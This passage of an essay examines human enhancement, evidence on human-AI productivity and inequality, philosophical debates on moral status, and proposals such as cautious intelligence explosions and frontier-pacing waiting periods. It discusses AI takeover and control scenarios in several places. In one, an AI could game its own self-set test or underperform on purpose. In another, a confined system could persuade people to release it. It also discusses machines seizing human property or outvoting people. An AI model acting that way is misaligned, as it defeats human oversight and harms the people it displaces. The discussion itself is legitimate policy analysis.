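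So far, human-AI pairs have not, on average, outperformed the better partner working alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, which produces text, code or images. The agents extracted 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Pairs beat people alone by 0.53, close to the earlier figure. Only 171 comparisons also measured the AI alone, and in those the pairs did worse than the better partner by 0.35. This loss looks larger than the earlier one, but the margins of error overlap too much to conclude that it has grown.

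The pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This fits the table, since a person who writes the introduction while the AI checks the figures cannot overrule the AI. But this is only a correlation, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The agents may also have misread some papers, since the researchers themselves checked only 30 at each stage.

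The comparisons of human-AI teams with whichever of the two does better alone cover only tasks that a person and an AI can each attempt alone, so they leave out work that neither could do without the other. Both meta-analyses also include only peer-reviewed experiments, so they mostly omit the newest models.

### Work that still needs a person

People still contribute a lot on longer projects. At Google DeepMind, people had to work on about 88% of code changes in September 2026. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения*, people also remain central to choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run went wrong. Gemini 4 Argon solved only about half the tasks in an internal test.

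The 88% could fall quickly or slowly. The share left entirely to agents rose by 4.4 percentage points between April and September, to 11.9%. If it keeps gaining that much every five months, agents will handle everything in a little over eight years. If it instead keeps growing by the same factor every five months, they will do so in about two years. Two data points can't show which path is right. The 88% also doesn't prove that each edit improved the code, since reviewers can make good work worse.

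By May 2026, AI was writing more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's products, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024, and one had not written any code in five months. An engineer like this is still useful if they choose the right things to build and notice when something is wrong, much as the centaur's human partner did.

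AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment that tested that kind of judgement directly. Researchers gave AI agents the main questions behind two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to spend. The papers' authors reviewed what the agents had written and rejected both attempts.

The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after quick tests on poor or artificial data. They abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. When problems came up in their own automated reviews, they added caveats instead of trying something else. Both runs ended with more than half of the budget for AI use unspent.

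Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers might also have preferred their own approach. But the failures are informative because most were not failures of technical skill. A person telling the agents on the second day to return to the better idea might have added a great deal. AI has advanced fastest on problems where it can check its own answers, so people can probably add the most where nobody can check an answer quickly.

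### Who gains more

An AI assistant could make people more equal by giving beginners what experts already know. In the research on writing and customer support that He and colleagues review, less experienced workers have gained the most. A new support agent, for example, can send a suggested reply that a veteran would have written without help. This kind of help narrows the gap by improving beginners' work, whereas the stimulants made puzzle-solvers more alike partly by impairing the best of them.

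The evidence from programming is mixed. For *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written functions in more than 30 million code contributions by 160,097 developers. They estimated that AI had raised quarterly output by 3.6%. Nearly all of that gain went to senior programmers, while early-career programmers who adopted AI showed no significant benefit. Daniotti and colleagues conclude that AI is widening the skill gap.

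A trial by METR in early 2025 found that experienced developers working on open-source projects took 19% longer when they could use AI. That result is out of date as a measure of current tools, and METR had difficulty replacing it. According to Uvik Software, a vendor that summarises such research, METR said in February 2026 that selection effects had made its newer results unreliable, meaning the people or tasks in the study may not have been typical.

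He and colleagues followed a single company for longer, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of code changes per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, with colleagues whose AI use didn't change during the same months as a control group. Of the 802 developers in the sample, 564 were active long enough to include in the estimates.

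| Level | Developers | More code changes after adopting AI |
|---|---|---|
| Individual contributor | 163 | 27% |
| Senior | 110 | 42% |
| Staff | 55 | 39% |
| Principal | 16 | 38% |
| Management | 42 | 86% |

The differences among the four engineering levels were small enough to be due to chance. Managers gained the most, probably because they had written little code before. If everyone else gained about the same percentage, the ratios between them stayed about the same while the absolute differences grew.

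The gains also grew with use. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer first started using the tools, then kept rising, and the heaviest users pulled well ahead of everyone else. Heavy use may partly be a result of high productivity, because productive developers have more work to give an AI. The first developers to adopt AI were already far more productive than their colleagues, so even a tool that helps everyone equally can widen a gap if the strongest people adopt it first.

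The difference between these results seems to depend mainly on whether the user can accept the AI's answer as it is. A support agent can usually send a polite and accurate reply without changing it. A programmer has to notice when plausible code will break something elsewhere, and He and colleagues cite evidence that this ability remains concentrated among experienced developers. As AI makes fewer mistakes, more programming may come to resemble customer support. Beginners would then benefit almost as much as experts, but employers would have less reason to pay for either.

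These studies include only people who have the job. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports a Stanford analysis in which employment among younger software developers had fallen 20% since its peak in late 2022. AI may not be the only cause. But if companies stop hiring beginners, a study could find that AI makes a firm's programmers more equal, even though the people the firm would have hired get nothing. Beginners who never practise may also fail to develop the judgement that makes experts useful.

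### More code, few more products

At the company that He and colleagues studied, output per active developer rose from 21.2 code changes a month to 44.3. Better AI and more use of it explain only part of this increase, because some of it was common to the whole company. The study's main estimate is that adopting and using AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. The median size of the changes also nearly doubled, and a larger proportion of them added new features.

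A count of code changes doesn't show what the software accomplishes. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared coding activity with the software it produced, using data on more than 100,000 developers. Autocomplete tools raised coding activity by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of finished releases by 30%. For the latest tools, Quartz (2026) reports 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but app use did not increase.

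Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. If the two start out equally important, then Y = (½A^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3), where Y is output, A is AI effort and H is human effort, all starting at 1. Doubling A while H stays at 1 raises output by 21%, and making A infinite raises it by only 26%.

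The limit doubles if people's effort doubles, so enhancing people would be very valuable here. The limit comes from the same kind of fixed human step that held back the engineer with a brain implant. While it lasts, workers also have some bargaining power, because the AI's output is worth little without them.

But a company can also remove the bottleneck by taking people out of the review process. As the amount of code grew at the company with the doubling goal, the load on each human reviewer roughly doubled. People went from reviewing 89% of changes to 68%, while AI went from reviewing about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also commented on fewer changes, down from about 39% to 21%, and approved most of the rest without comment.

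Code quality did not visibly fall. Developers reversed no larger a share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures can miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Much of the human review had been adding little, unless quality fell in ways the company won't discover until later. Either way, the reviewers at the bottleneck lost part of their role within a year, well before anyone could have enhanced them.

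### Who gets the strongest models

Equal access to AI assistance would require everyone to be able to use the same models at the same time, as much as they wanted. Companies have been releasing their strongest models in stages. Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected cybersecurity teams and its own staff, in a version without the usual restrictions on hacking. Paying customers got access next, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). Four weeks later, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, a successor for software and security work that only a subset of security teams could use at first (Help Net Security, *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors*, 2026).

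There is a good reason for this, because a model that can find serious flaws in software helps attackers as well as defenders, and giving defenders a head start protects even people who never use the model. But the head start still leaves the company and its chosen partners ahead of everyone else. Google cofounder Sergey Brin said in October that Google would be a couple of models further on by the time the public saw the video of his comments.

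Rich and poor customers pay the same price. Argon and Carbon both launched at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and both prices were due to double later. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. A student with a few questions can easily afford this, but agents that work all day use far more tokens. At the company with the doubling goal, spending on one coding tool had reached $856 per developer per month by April 2026. That is about 9% of a $10,000 monthly income and 86% of a $1,000 one.

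In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day. Over 20 working days, that comes to $48,000, about 56 times what those developers used in April. A freelance programmer may have access to the same model but could never afford to use it that much.

Countries seem to be becoming more equal in their use of AI, at least for programming. Daniotti and colleagues estimate that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States, and that the American lead over other countries is shrinking. But their data come from people who already publish code online, and measure how often programmers use AI rather than which model they use, so someone with an old free model could look the same as someone with the newest paid one.

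### Closer to one another, further from the AI

Even if everyone had the same assistant, people could become more equal to one another while falling further behind the AI. The experiment on fake hotel reviews suggests how this could happen. People were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time, so using the AI closed 78% of the gap.

Suppose users always close 80% of the gap between their own score and an AI's when the AI scores higher, and gain nothing when it scores lower. Working alone, a novice scores 40 and an expert 80, on a scale where twice the score means twice the useful work.

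| AI's score | Novice with AI | Expert with AI | Expert ÷ novice | AI ÷ novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 80 | 2.00 | |
| 60 | 56 | 80 | 1.43 | 1.07 |
| 160 | 136 | 144 | 1.06 | 1.18 |
| 640 | 520 | 528 | 1.02 | 1.23 |

By the last row, the novice and the expert are almost equal, but the AI's lead over the novice has grown from 4 points to 120, and the ratio of the AI's score to the novice's has grown too. If both users accepted everything the AI produced unchanged, they would each score 640, but neither would be adding anything.

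The novice's own ability hasn't changed either. If the provider closes her account, her score falls from 520 to 40. An expert's falls to 80, again twice the novice's. If both had spent years letting the AI do their thinking, their scores might fall even lower. Erler and Müller's distinction between changing a person and giving them a tool matters here, because a drug company or surgeon can't take back an ability this way from someone whose brain has permanently changed.

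The gap between users and the AI's owners can grow for a different reason. If a million users each gain $1,000 a month from an assistant and pay $200 for it, each user is $800 a month better off, while the owner collects $200 million a month. Competition between AI companies should lower the $200 price, but competition between users will also reduce the $1,000 gain. A lawyer who drafts contracts twice as fast can't charge the old price for long if every other lawyer has the same assistant.

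At He and colleagues' company, monthly spending per developer on the coding tool Claude Code rose about 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, while the number of code changes per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Some of the extra spending replaced an older tool, so the company's total AI bill may have risen less steeply. Still, far more money went to an AI company for each code change. The developers' pay depends on whether their employer still needs them to produce code changes.

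## Whether equal rights can survive large differences in ability

A programmer whose employer no longer needs her keeps her vote, her property and her right to a fair trial. In a society with posthumans and superhuman AI, she could lose these rights in two ways. Far more capable beings might matter more morally than she does, in which case she would no longer deserve equal standing. Or she might still deserve it but be unable to make anyone respect it.

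### Fukuyama's human essence

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama wrote in 2004 that equality might be the first victim of human enhancement. He argued that people believe in equal rights because they think everyone shares a human essence that matters far more than differences in skin colour, beauty or even intelligence. He saw enhancement as an attempt to modify that essence, and asked "what rights will these enhanced creatures claim", and what rights the people left behind would have.

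In *Enhancing Equality*, the philosopher Julian Savulescu quotes this passage and replies that equality is a rule about how to treat people, not a description of them. People already differ in health, strength and intelligence, but under the rule one person's hunger or pain counts as much as another's. He imagines a caterer dividing a birthday cake equally among ten children. Even if the caterer fed one child beforehand or hypnotised another into disliking cake, he should still cut ten equal slices. Making some people more intelligent wouldn't change the rule either.

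This is a good answer if Fukuyama meant that enhancement would make equal rights a mistake, but he may have meant that people would stop believing in them. Savulescu calls this speculation without robust evidence, and suggests that the opposite could happen. A musician enhanced by the state would owe a debt to the taxpayers who paid for it, and might feel more solidarity with them than a musician who owes her talent to luck. That is also speculation. Graduates of public universities owe taxpayers a similar debt, and it is hard to say how many of them feel it.

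Savulescu is more convincing on how unequal people already are. He cites a 1993 US survey of 26,000 people, in which 22% could not reliably do anything harder than add two entries on a bank deposit slip. Another 27% could work out things like the difference in price between two tickets, but not a car's miles per gallon. The US Department of Education judged that both groups lacked the literacy needed to exercise the rights and responsibilities of citizenship fully. Savulescu would use enhancement to help such people first, perhaps everyone with an IQ below 100. Some of this would be very cheap. Iodine deficiency in pregnancy lowers a child's IQ by 10 to 15 points, which is more than parents could expect to gain today by choosing among ten embryos. Iodising salt to prevent it costs two or three cents per person per year.

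Citizens in the lowest ability group have the same vote as those in the highest, so equal rights can coexist with large differences in ability. But in Savulescu's story a caterer cuts the cake, and changing the children doesn't give them control over how it is divided. Strongly enhanced people would have a great deal of influence over who divides society's resources.

### A line that all persons cross

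A being's moral status is how much it counts in its own right, compared with other beings. On the threshold view, everyone above a certain line has the same status, however far above it they are. Buchanan (2009), in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement*, draws the line at personhood, which he understands as the capacity to act on reasons, to hold others accountable and to be held accountable by them. A slow reasoner and a brilliant one can both make a promise and demand an explanation when someone else breaks one. If a drug made the slow one brilliant, Buchanan thinks the result would be "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being".

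The threshold view bases equal rights on a capacity that ordinary people have and that enhancement wouldn't take away from anyone. It therefore protects those rights without relying on Fukuyama's idea of a human essence.

A threshold for full moral status is hard to justify. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* describes a common objection, that it seems arbitrary to give full status to a being with just enough of some capacity and deny it to one with slightly less. People accept an arbitrary voting age because it is convenient, but a being's moral worth shouldn't depend on convenience. The law protects a man with advanced dementia from robbery, yet he might fall below a threshold based on reasoning. Most adults are well above that threshold, so their equal status would be at risk only if there were a second, higher one.

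### Agar's case for a higher status

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* that there is probably a moral status above that of persons. He distinguishes strong thresholds, above which no improvement changes a being's status, from weak ones, above which moderate improvements don't change it but very large ones might. A language school uses weak thresholds when it sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. Intermediate students vary a good deal, but each stays in the class until good enough to move up. Perhaps all humans are like the intermediate students, with different abilities but the same moral status. Agar calls beings with the higher status "post-persons".

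Buchanan objects that nobody has described what would qualify a being for this higher status. Agar replies that we should expect this. He argues that if the qualification is a mental capacity, people who lack that capacity could not properly understand it, and anyone who could do the required reasoning, even haltingly, would already have the higher status.

Agar therefore argues indirectly. We know of three levels of moral status, those of rocks, sentient animals and persons. Practical reasoning, like mathematics, can improve without limit, so he thinks it would be surprising if no level existed above persons. He adds that people should defer to sincere and more intelligent beings on whether one exists, as a moderately talented mathematics student defers to a much better one.

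Three cases are very few to generalise from. Each step between them also adds a new kind of capacity, first the ability to feel and then the ability to act on reasons, and being better at reasoning isn't obviously another new kind. Deference is also riskier here than in mathematics, because a mathematician gains nothing if 0.99 recurring equals 1, while beings who concluded that they outranked people would benefit from that conclusion. They could be sincere and still be wrong, as slave owners often were.

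Agar thinks it would be wrong to create post-persons, even if they always treated people exactly as people deserved. Today it may be acceptable to sacrifice a few power-plant workers to stop a reactor from destroying a town, but not to kill someone in an experiment, however useful the results. Agar suspects that people are protected from such experiments only because no being has a higher moral status. Researchers kill rhesus monkeys in experiments to find treatments for people, and a doctor who gave one of those treatments to a monkey ahead of a human patient would face vigorous protests. Post-persons might have an equally good justification for experimenting on people. Since nobody has a duty to create post-persons, Agar would avoid any cognitive enhancement that risked creating them.

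*The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (Douglas, 2012) accepts that a higher status may be possible but finds a flaw in the comparison with monkeys. People often mistreat animals, whereas Agar assumes that post-persons would never mistreat people. The right comparison is with a world in which people treated animals only in morally justified ways, and it isn't clear that monkeys would be worse off there than in a world without people.

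Douglas also argues that post-persons might be worth creating even if ordinary people suffered as a result. He imagines an observer deciding whether to add persons to a world that contains only other animals. The animals would be worse off, but many of the persons would have rich and fulfilling lives, and adding them doesn't seem clearly wrong. Existing people might also become post-persons, which would make them harder to sacrifice.

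If Douglas is right about the value of post-persons' lives, that could justify creating them, but it wouldn't make people equal. The fulfilling lives of post-persons would not compensate a woman who cannot be enhanced for ranking below them. His point about existing people makes equal access far more important, because anyone unable to get the enhancement would have lower moral status as well as lower ability.

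### One dose for two patients

Suppose Ines, who is enhanced, and Paul, who isn't, have swallowed the same poison, and the hospital has one dose of antidote. On the threshold view they have equal moral status, but this doesn't settle who should get the antidote. A lottery would give each an even chance. A hospital that tried to save the most years of life would choose Ines if she could expect to live another 150 years and Paul another 40. It might also choose her if she were the only engineer who could stop a nearby dam from failing. Hospitals could use the same reasons to choose between two unenhanced patients, and a doctor who saves a 20-year-old before an 80-year-old need not think the older patient matters less.

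The two views can lead to different decisions when the stakes are unequal. Suppose Paul will die without the dose, while Ines will only lose her hearing for a month. If they have equal status, Paul should get it. But if Ines has the higher status Agar describes, the hospital might be right to let Paul die, much as people now kill animals for fairly small benefits. Most people would find that very hard to accept. This is some evidence for the threshold view, but not strong evidence, because a monkey able to consider the matter would presumably object to its own lower status too.

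The philosopher Jeff McMahan, whom Agar discusses, suggests that a higher status could also raise the number of lives that must be at stake before someone may be sacrificed. Suppose it is permissible to sacrifice an ordinary person to save 1,000 others, but a post-person only to save 10,000. In an emergency that threatened 5,000 people, the authorities could sacrifice Paul, an ordinary person, but not Ines, a post-person.

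Equal status might not help Paul much even if everyone accepted it, because the rule for comparing benefits would matter just as much to him. Suppose the same dose could save either Ines or five people like Paul, who each have 40 years ahead of them. A hospital that counted years would save the five if Ines had 150 years ahead of her, since they have 200 between them. If she had 1,000, it would save her over as many as 24 people like Paul. The hospital would then be treating enhanced patients almost as though they had a higher status, even if nobody believed they did. It could avoid this by counting at most 40 years for each patient.

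### Hume's creatures who cannot resist

Paul would also need some way to make the hospital follow the rule. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, the philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures living among people but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought the laws of humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not restrain how people treated them. The creatures could own things only as long as people allowed it. As *Hume on Resentment* explains, they could obey, hand over their possessions and resent their inferior position, but they would have no part in the conventions that create rights and duties. Hume wrote that dealings with them could not be called society, which requires "a degree of equality".

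Hume's account of justice requires a degree of equality, but much less than equal ability. A thousand workers of average intelligence can strike, riot or vote against a government, so even the most brilliant minister has to take them into account. For Hume, people could fall far behind and keep their claim to justice, as long as they could still cause serious trouble together. They would lose it if they could not harm the stronger side even by all acting together.

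One can reject this as a theory of justice and still take it seriously as a prediction. Many people think the strong owe justice to the weak precisely because the weak can't defend themselves. But Hume himself observed that Europeans had been tempted to see Native Americans as creatures of this sort, and had then thrown off the restraints of justice and even of humanity.

In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) similarly argues that the social contract, his term for the laws, morals and conventions by which people live together, has long been moving towards equality. Most countries ended slavery, and many replaced monarchs with elected governments. He attributes this trend to people's rough equality in intelligence and to the social emotions and talent for noticing cheating that evolution gave them. Far more intelligent minds would end that rough equality,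 as Hibbard forecast, and machines need not have these social traits.

*The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* (Hibbard, 2008) predicts that superintelligent minds with motives like ours would exclude everyone else from important decisions, as adults exclude children. Hibbard expects different legal rights to follow, and points out that the law already treats people differently according to their mental abilities. Some of these differences protect people, such as the US Supreme Court's 2002 ruling that executing people with intellectual disabilities is unconstitutional. Others have been brutal, such as the compulsory sterilisation of people with intellectual disabilities in the United States and elsewhere in the early twentieth century.

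Rough equality of intelligence can't explain the trend toward equal rights by itself, because people were about as equal in intelligence under the pharaohs as they are now. But it may still have been necessary, because slaves and peasants could organise, argue and fight about as well as their masters, so they always had some chance of winning.

### Children, disabled people and small states

Some groups have rights even though they couldn't win a fight for them. A two-year-old can't argue her case, but anyone who injures her may go to prison. Under the 2006 United Nations convention on disability, people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has one vote in the UN General Assembly, the same as India.

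People with less ability can have narrower rights than able adults. A two-year-old, for example, is protected but cannot vote, and her parents decide where she lives. If unenhanced people had the rights of children, they might be safe and comfortable without having any say in how society worked.

Children, disabled people and small states also depend on stronger parties who have their own reasons to help. Every adult was once a child, and most parents love their children. Anyone could become disabled. Large states don't want their rivals to take over small ones. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, Kuwait regained its independence within seven months because much stronger countries fought for it.

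Some posthumans would have reasons like these. They might love unenhanced parents or friends. They wouldn't expect to become unenhanced themselves, but if each generation of enhancements soon made the last one obsolete, as Sparrow fears, they could expect to end up among the less able. They would then have a selfish reason to support strong rights for people who had fallen behind.

A superhuman AI would have no parents and no old age to prepare for. It would protect people only if it cared about them or if protecting them served some other purpose. Hibbard wanted governments to require by regulation that such AI care about people.

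### Whether rulers need people to work

People who can't overpower a government may still be useful to it. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that this usefulness underpins the modern social contract. They compare AI to oil. In many resource-rich states, rulers get their money from natural resources instead of taxes on people's work, so they have little reason to invest in their citizens. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get their wealth from AI to have the same weak incentive to invest in people.

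Schooling shows how the incentive could change. Suppose a state spends $120,000 on educating a child, who then pays $15,000 a year in tax for 40 years. The state gets $600,000 back, so even a ruler who cares nothing for the child has a reason to build schools. If AI lowers wages until the same person pays only $1,500 a year, the state gets back $60,000 and loses money on every pupil. A selfish ruler would then have no financial reason to pay for schools, though a generous one still would pay for them.

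Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first and then replace more senior employees. In their example, an AI system does a junior employee's work better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. Eventually even outstanding talent would be worth little compared with capital and control over AI, and people born without either would have no way to rise.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues from the same year, extends the argument to culture and government. According to the paper, these institutions have served people partly because they needed people to function. As AI replaced people in one role after another, people could lose influence over all of these institutions even if no machines rebelled. Losses in one area could also cause losses in another. For example, companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth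 to influence the laws that protect workers.

Norway is a partial counterexample to the comparison with oil. It was already a democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one, so strong institutions can survive a source of wealth that needs few workers. Retired people also show that labour is not the only basis for political rights. Most do no paid work, but governments pay them large pensions, partly because they vote.

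But Norway still needs teachers, police officers and taxpayers, and pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves, so neither case shows what would happen if hardly anyone's work were needed. The power of a vote also depends on other people's cooperation. A president who loses an election and refuses to leave needs soldiers and officials who will obey. Hibbard warned that intelligent weapons would let a small group rule without citizen soldiers, and AI could replace the officials too.

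Drago and Laine don't think this outcome is inevitable. They want developers to build AI that extends what people can do, so that people stay economically relevant, and they want stronger democratic institutions before the incentives change. Such AI may not keep people relevant for long, since at the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI took over much of the code review within about a year.

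### Shared law or shared values

Hanson accepts that people will eventually have few useful skills to offer and, as in his debate with Yudkowsky, relies on law and property rights to protect them. When he asked his students what kind of robots they would like, most wanted weak and stupid ones that would stay lower in status. In *Prefer law to values*, he calls this a mistake. Someone choosing a country to retire in would want low prices, people they liked, and protection from theft and violence. They wouldn't look for short, sickly inhabitants or study how the inhabitants answer surveys about their values. He argues that people should likewise want capable machines that obey a law acceptable to both sides.

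Chalmers objected that a much more powerful system might have little reason to obey human laws. Hanson gives part of his answer in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, where he wants people and machines to live intermingled, so that many alliances include both, and to settle all their disputes through the same institutions. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he recommends strictly enforcing retirement and bequest contracts, which older generations could use to save for themselves and to pay younger ones to stay loyal. If the courts broke those contracts, everyone else's contracts would look less secure.

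*Might law save us from uncaring AI* starts with a simple test. Powerful creatures would seem to have reason to take people's property if it was worth more to them, after the cost of stealing it, than whatever people would produce with it. Hanson's argument adds the cost of damaging trust. Suppose people own 1% of all wealth and machines own 99%. If the machines seized the people's share, and this made contracts less reliable and so reduced total wealth by 2%, they would have 98% of the original total, which is less than they started with. If people owned only 0.01%, a loss of just over 0.01% would be enough to deter the machines, so people could become safer as their share shrank.

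This protection works only if breaking promises to people makes machines distrust one another, and history suggests that it might not. The United States broke many treaties with Native American nations while its courts kept enforcing contracts between settlers. The settlers could see that they belonged to a different group, and so could machines. Hanson's advice to live intermingled is meant to make such a division less likely, but the difference between biological people and machines would be hard to hide.

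Machines may also need law less than people do. The abstract of *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a University of Oxford lecture on law and advanced AI, says that rules are valuable because people have limited memories, show favouritism and struggle to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without these limits have less reason to value the rule of law. Hanson expects the risk of wider disorder to deter machines from abandoning contract law, but they could abandon it without that disorder if they had another way to keep the peace among themselves.

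Hanson concedes that his approach won't work in every scenario. He compares it with an ideal that Chalmers describes, in which developers could prove that AI systems, and any systems they go on to build, would keep benign values. Enforcing contracts looks easier than that, but people can pursue both, and a system that cared even slightly about people would have another reason to keep its promises to them.

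Law-abiding machines could still use the law against people. In a comment on *Chalmers Reply #2*, one reader imagined 100 trillion AI systems voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal. The AI systems would pay for the air of everyone already alive, but anyone born later would have to buy it at the market price. Ten billion humans would have no legal grounds to object. The reader added that hyperinflation could wipe out people's savings. Under Hanson's arrangement, people would therefore need some say in how the laws changed, but one vote each would give them very little influence if machines could vote too.

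## Proposals to limit the gap by constraint

If machines could one day outvote people, people should make rules before that happens. The main proposals would constrain what machines value, the order in which people and machines improve, the speed of AI development, access to enhancement, or competition.

### Regulating what machines value

Hibbard proposed in 2005 that governments regulate the motives of any machine significantly more intelligent than a person. Engineers can choose a machine's motives, unlike the motives people evolved. The law would require every such machine to value the long-term happiness of all humans, as people themselves express it. The machine would give priority to the least happy, so that a contented majority could not use it to oppress a minority. It would be allowed to add computing power only if it predicted that the extra accuracy would make people happier overall.

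Hibbard would apply the same idea to uploads. People could move into a superior machine brain only if they accepted modified values, because superhuman intelligence combined with ordinary selfishness and hostility to outsiders would threaten everyone else. He thinks they would remain the same people, since they would start with all their old habits and lose only those that conflicted with the new values. That is open to doubt, because a father who uploaded on these terms might gradually stop caring more about his own daughter than about a stranger's.

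This would protect equality among people, though it would not make them as intelligent as machines. If every superhuman machine served everybody, no one could use one to rule the others. This would work only if engineers could install the right values and keep them in place. Chalmers points out that in a crisis, a well-meaning system might need to build a powerful successor immediately, with no time to get the successor's values right.

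Hibbard wanted a public movement, like those for consumer safety and the environment, to win these laws and then extend them by treaty. He opposed a complete ban because he expected outlaw projects to become easier to hide, and he thought regulated superhuman machines would be good at finding them. Governments would also fund the regulated projects to help them out-compete the outlaws. His programme is therefore hard to combine with a slowdown, because projects that have to stay ahead of outlaws can't wait for people to catch up.

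### Raising people before each step

Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, proposes that an AI system improve itself in steps and wait at each one until people are about as intelligent as it is. At each step, the system would devise a test of whether they were, much as the Turing test checks whether a machine can pass for a person. If people fell short, it would find a way to enhance their nervous systems, treating this as one more engineering problem to solve before its next improvement.

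Cortese argues that the danger comes from one agent being far more intelligent than the others. If everyone improves together, nobody is superintelligent compared with anyone else. He also expects many equal minds to reach better answers than a single superior one, because they would work independently and then debate the results.

In this scheme, the AI system sets and marks the test that decides whether it may continue. It could choose an easy test, or do badly on purpose so that people appeared to match it. Its goal of raising people to its level would also have to survive repeated self-modification, and Cortese hoped to avoid having to design goals that could do that.

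People who refuse enhancement are a further problem. If the system waits for them, any one person can stop all progress. If it enhances them anyway, it violates the self-determination that Cortese considers central to being human. If it goes on without them, they end up with less ability despite having had equal access.

Cortese accepts that AI can modify itself more easily than people can, partly because people must change slowly enough to remain themselves, whereas AI has no evolved fear of death to hold it back. He suggests gradual uploading as a remedy, since people who had become software could edit themselves too.

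### Ten years in lock step

Suppose again that biological people improve at a continuous rate of 0.02 a year and an unconstrained AI system at 1.0. After ten years, people would be 1.22 times as capable as they were at the start, and the system about 22,000 times. A rule that kept the system level with people would leave it about 1/18,000 as capable as it could have been. A developer that broke the rule for one year would have a system about 2.7 times as capable as those of developers that had obeyed it.

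The table shows how this changes if people can improve faster.

| People's growth rate | People's gain in ten years | Factor the AI system forgoes | Lead from one year of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.2 times | 18,000 | 2.7 times |
| 0.2 | 7.4 times | 3,000 | 2.2 times |
| 0.5 | 148 times | 148 | 1.6 times |
| 0.8 | 3,000 times | 7.4 | 1.2 times |

Faster human enhancement makes the rule easier to follow and less rewarding to break. Cortese's scheme gives the AI system a reason to speed up human enhancement, because its own progress depends on that of humans. But no drug, genetic method or implant has come close to the rates in the lower rows of the table, and perhaps only uploads could reach them.

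Allowing AI a limited lead would do little to avoid the slowdown. If the rule let AI become seven times as capable as people, it would reach that limit in about two years, and its growth would then slow to 2% a year again.

If Anyone Builds It's *Why would making humans smarter help?* proposes that governments shut down frontier AI development before anyone tries to enhance people. Researchers enhanced to a step or two above Einstein's level would then spend years or decades working out how to build a superintelligence safely. The page warns that the plan would fail if AI development continued, because enhanced researchers could not win a race against AI companies. It accepts that people might reasonably fear a power grab by such a team, and recommends choosing visibly altruistic members, enhancing them slowly and designing their institution well. If the plan relied on genetic enhancement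 from birth, the shutdown would probably have to last until at least the 2060s.

### Slowing AI down

Chalmers describes a "cautious intelligence explosion", in which developers give the first advanced systems a strong aversion to creating successors. People could study those systems before deciding whether to build the next generation, which would start with the same aversion. He would also keep early systems in simulated worlds and slow the simulation down if people needed more time.

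Chalmers calls the cautious explosion very far from foolproof. Commercial and military competition would tempt developers to leave out the aversion. Confinement would also fail once a system became intelligent enough to work out what to say to get people to release it.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, favours a slowdown that a regulator could impose. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argued that companies should slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) recommended a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones.

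Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also postponed its next model's pretraining, the initial stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei said no safety incident prompted the delay, and that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

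The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks this figure is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Most of Anthropic's research continued during the delay.

Waiting periods would have more effect if companies kept to them throughout the intelligence explosion. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated that a 60-day waiting period would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by only 126 days.

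| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
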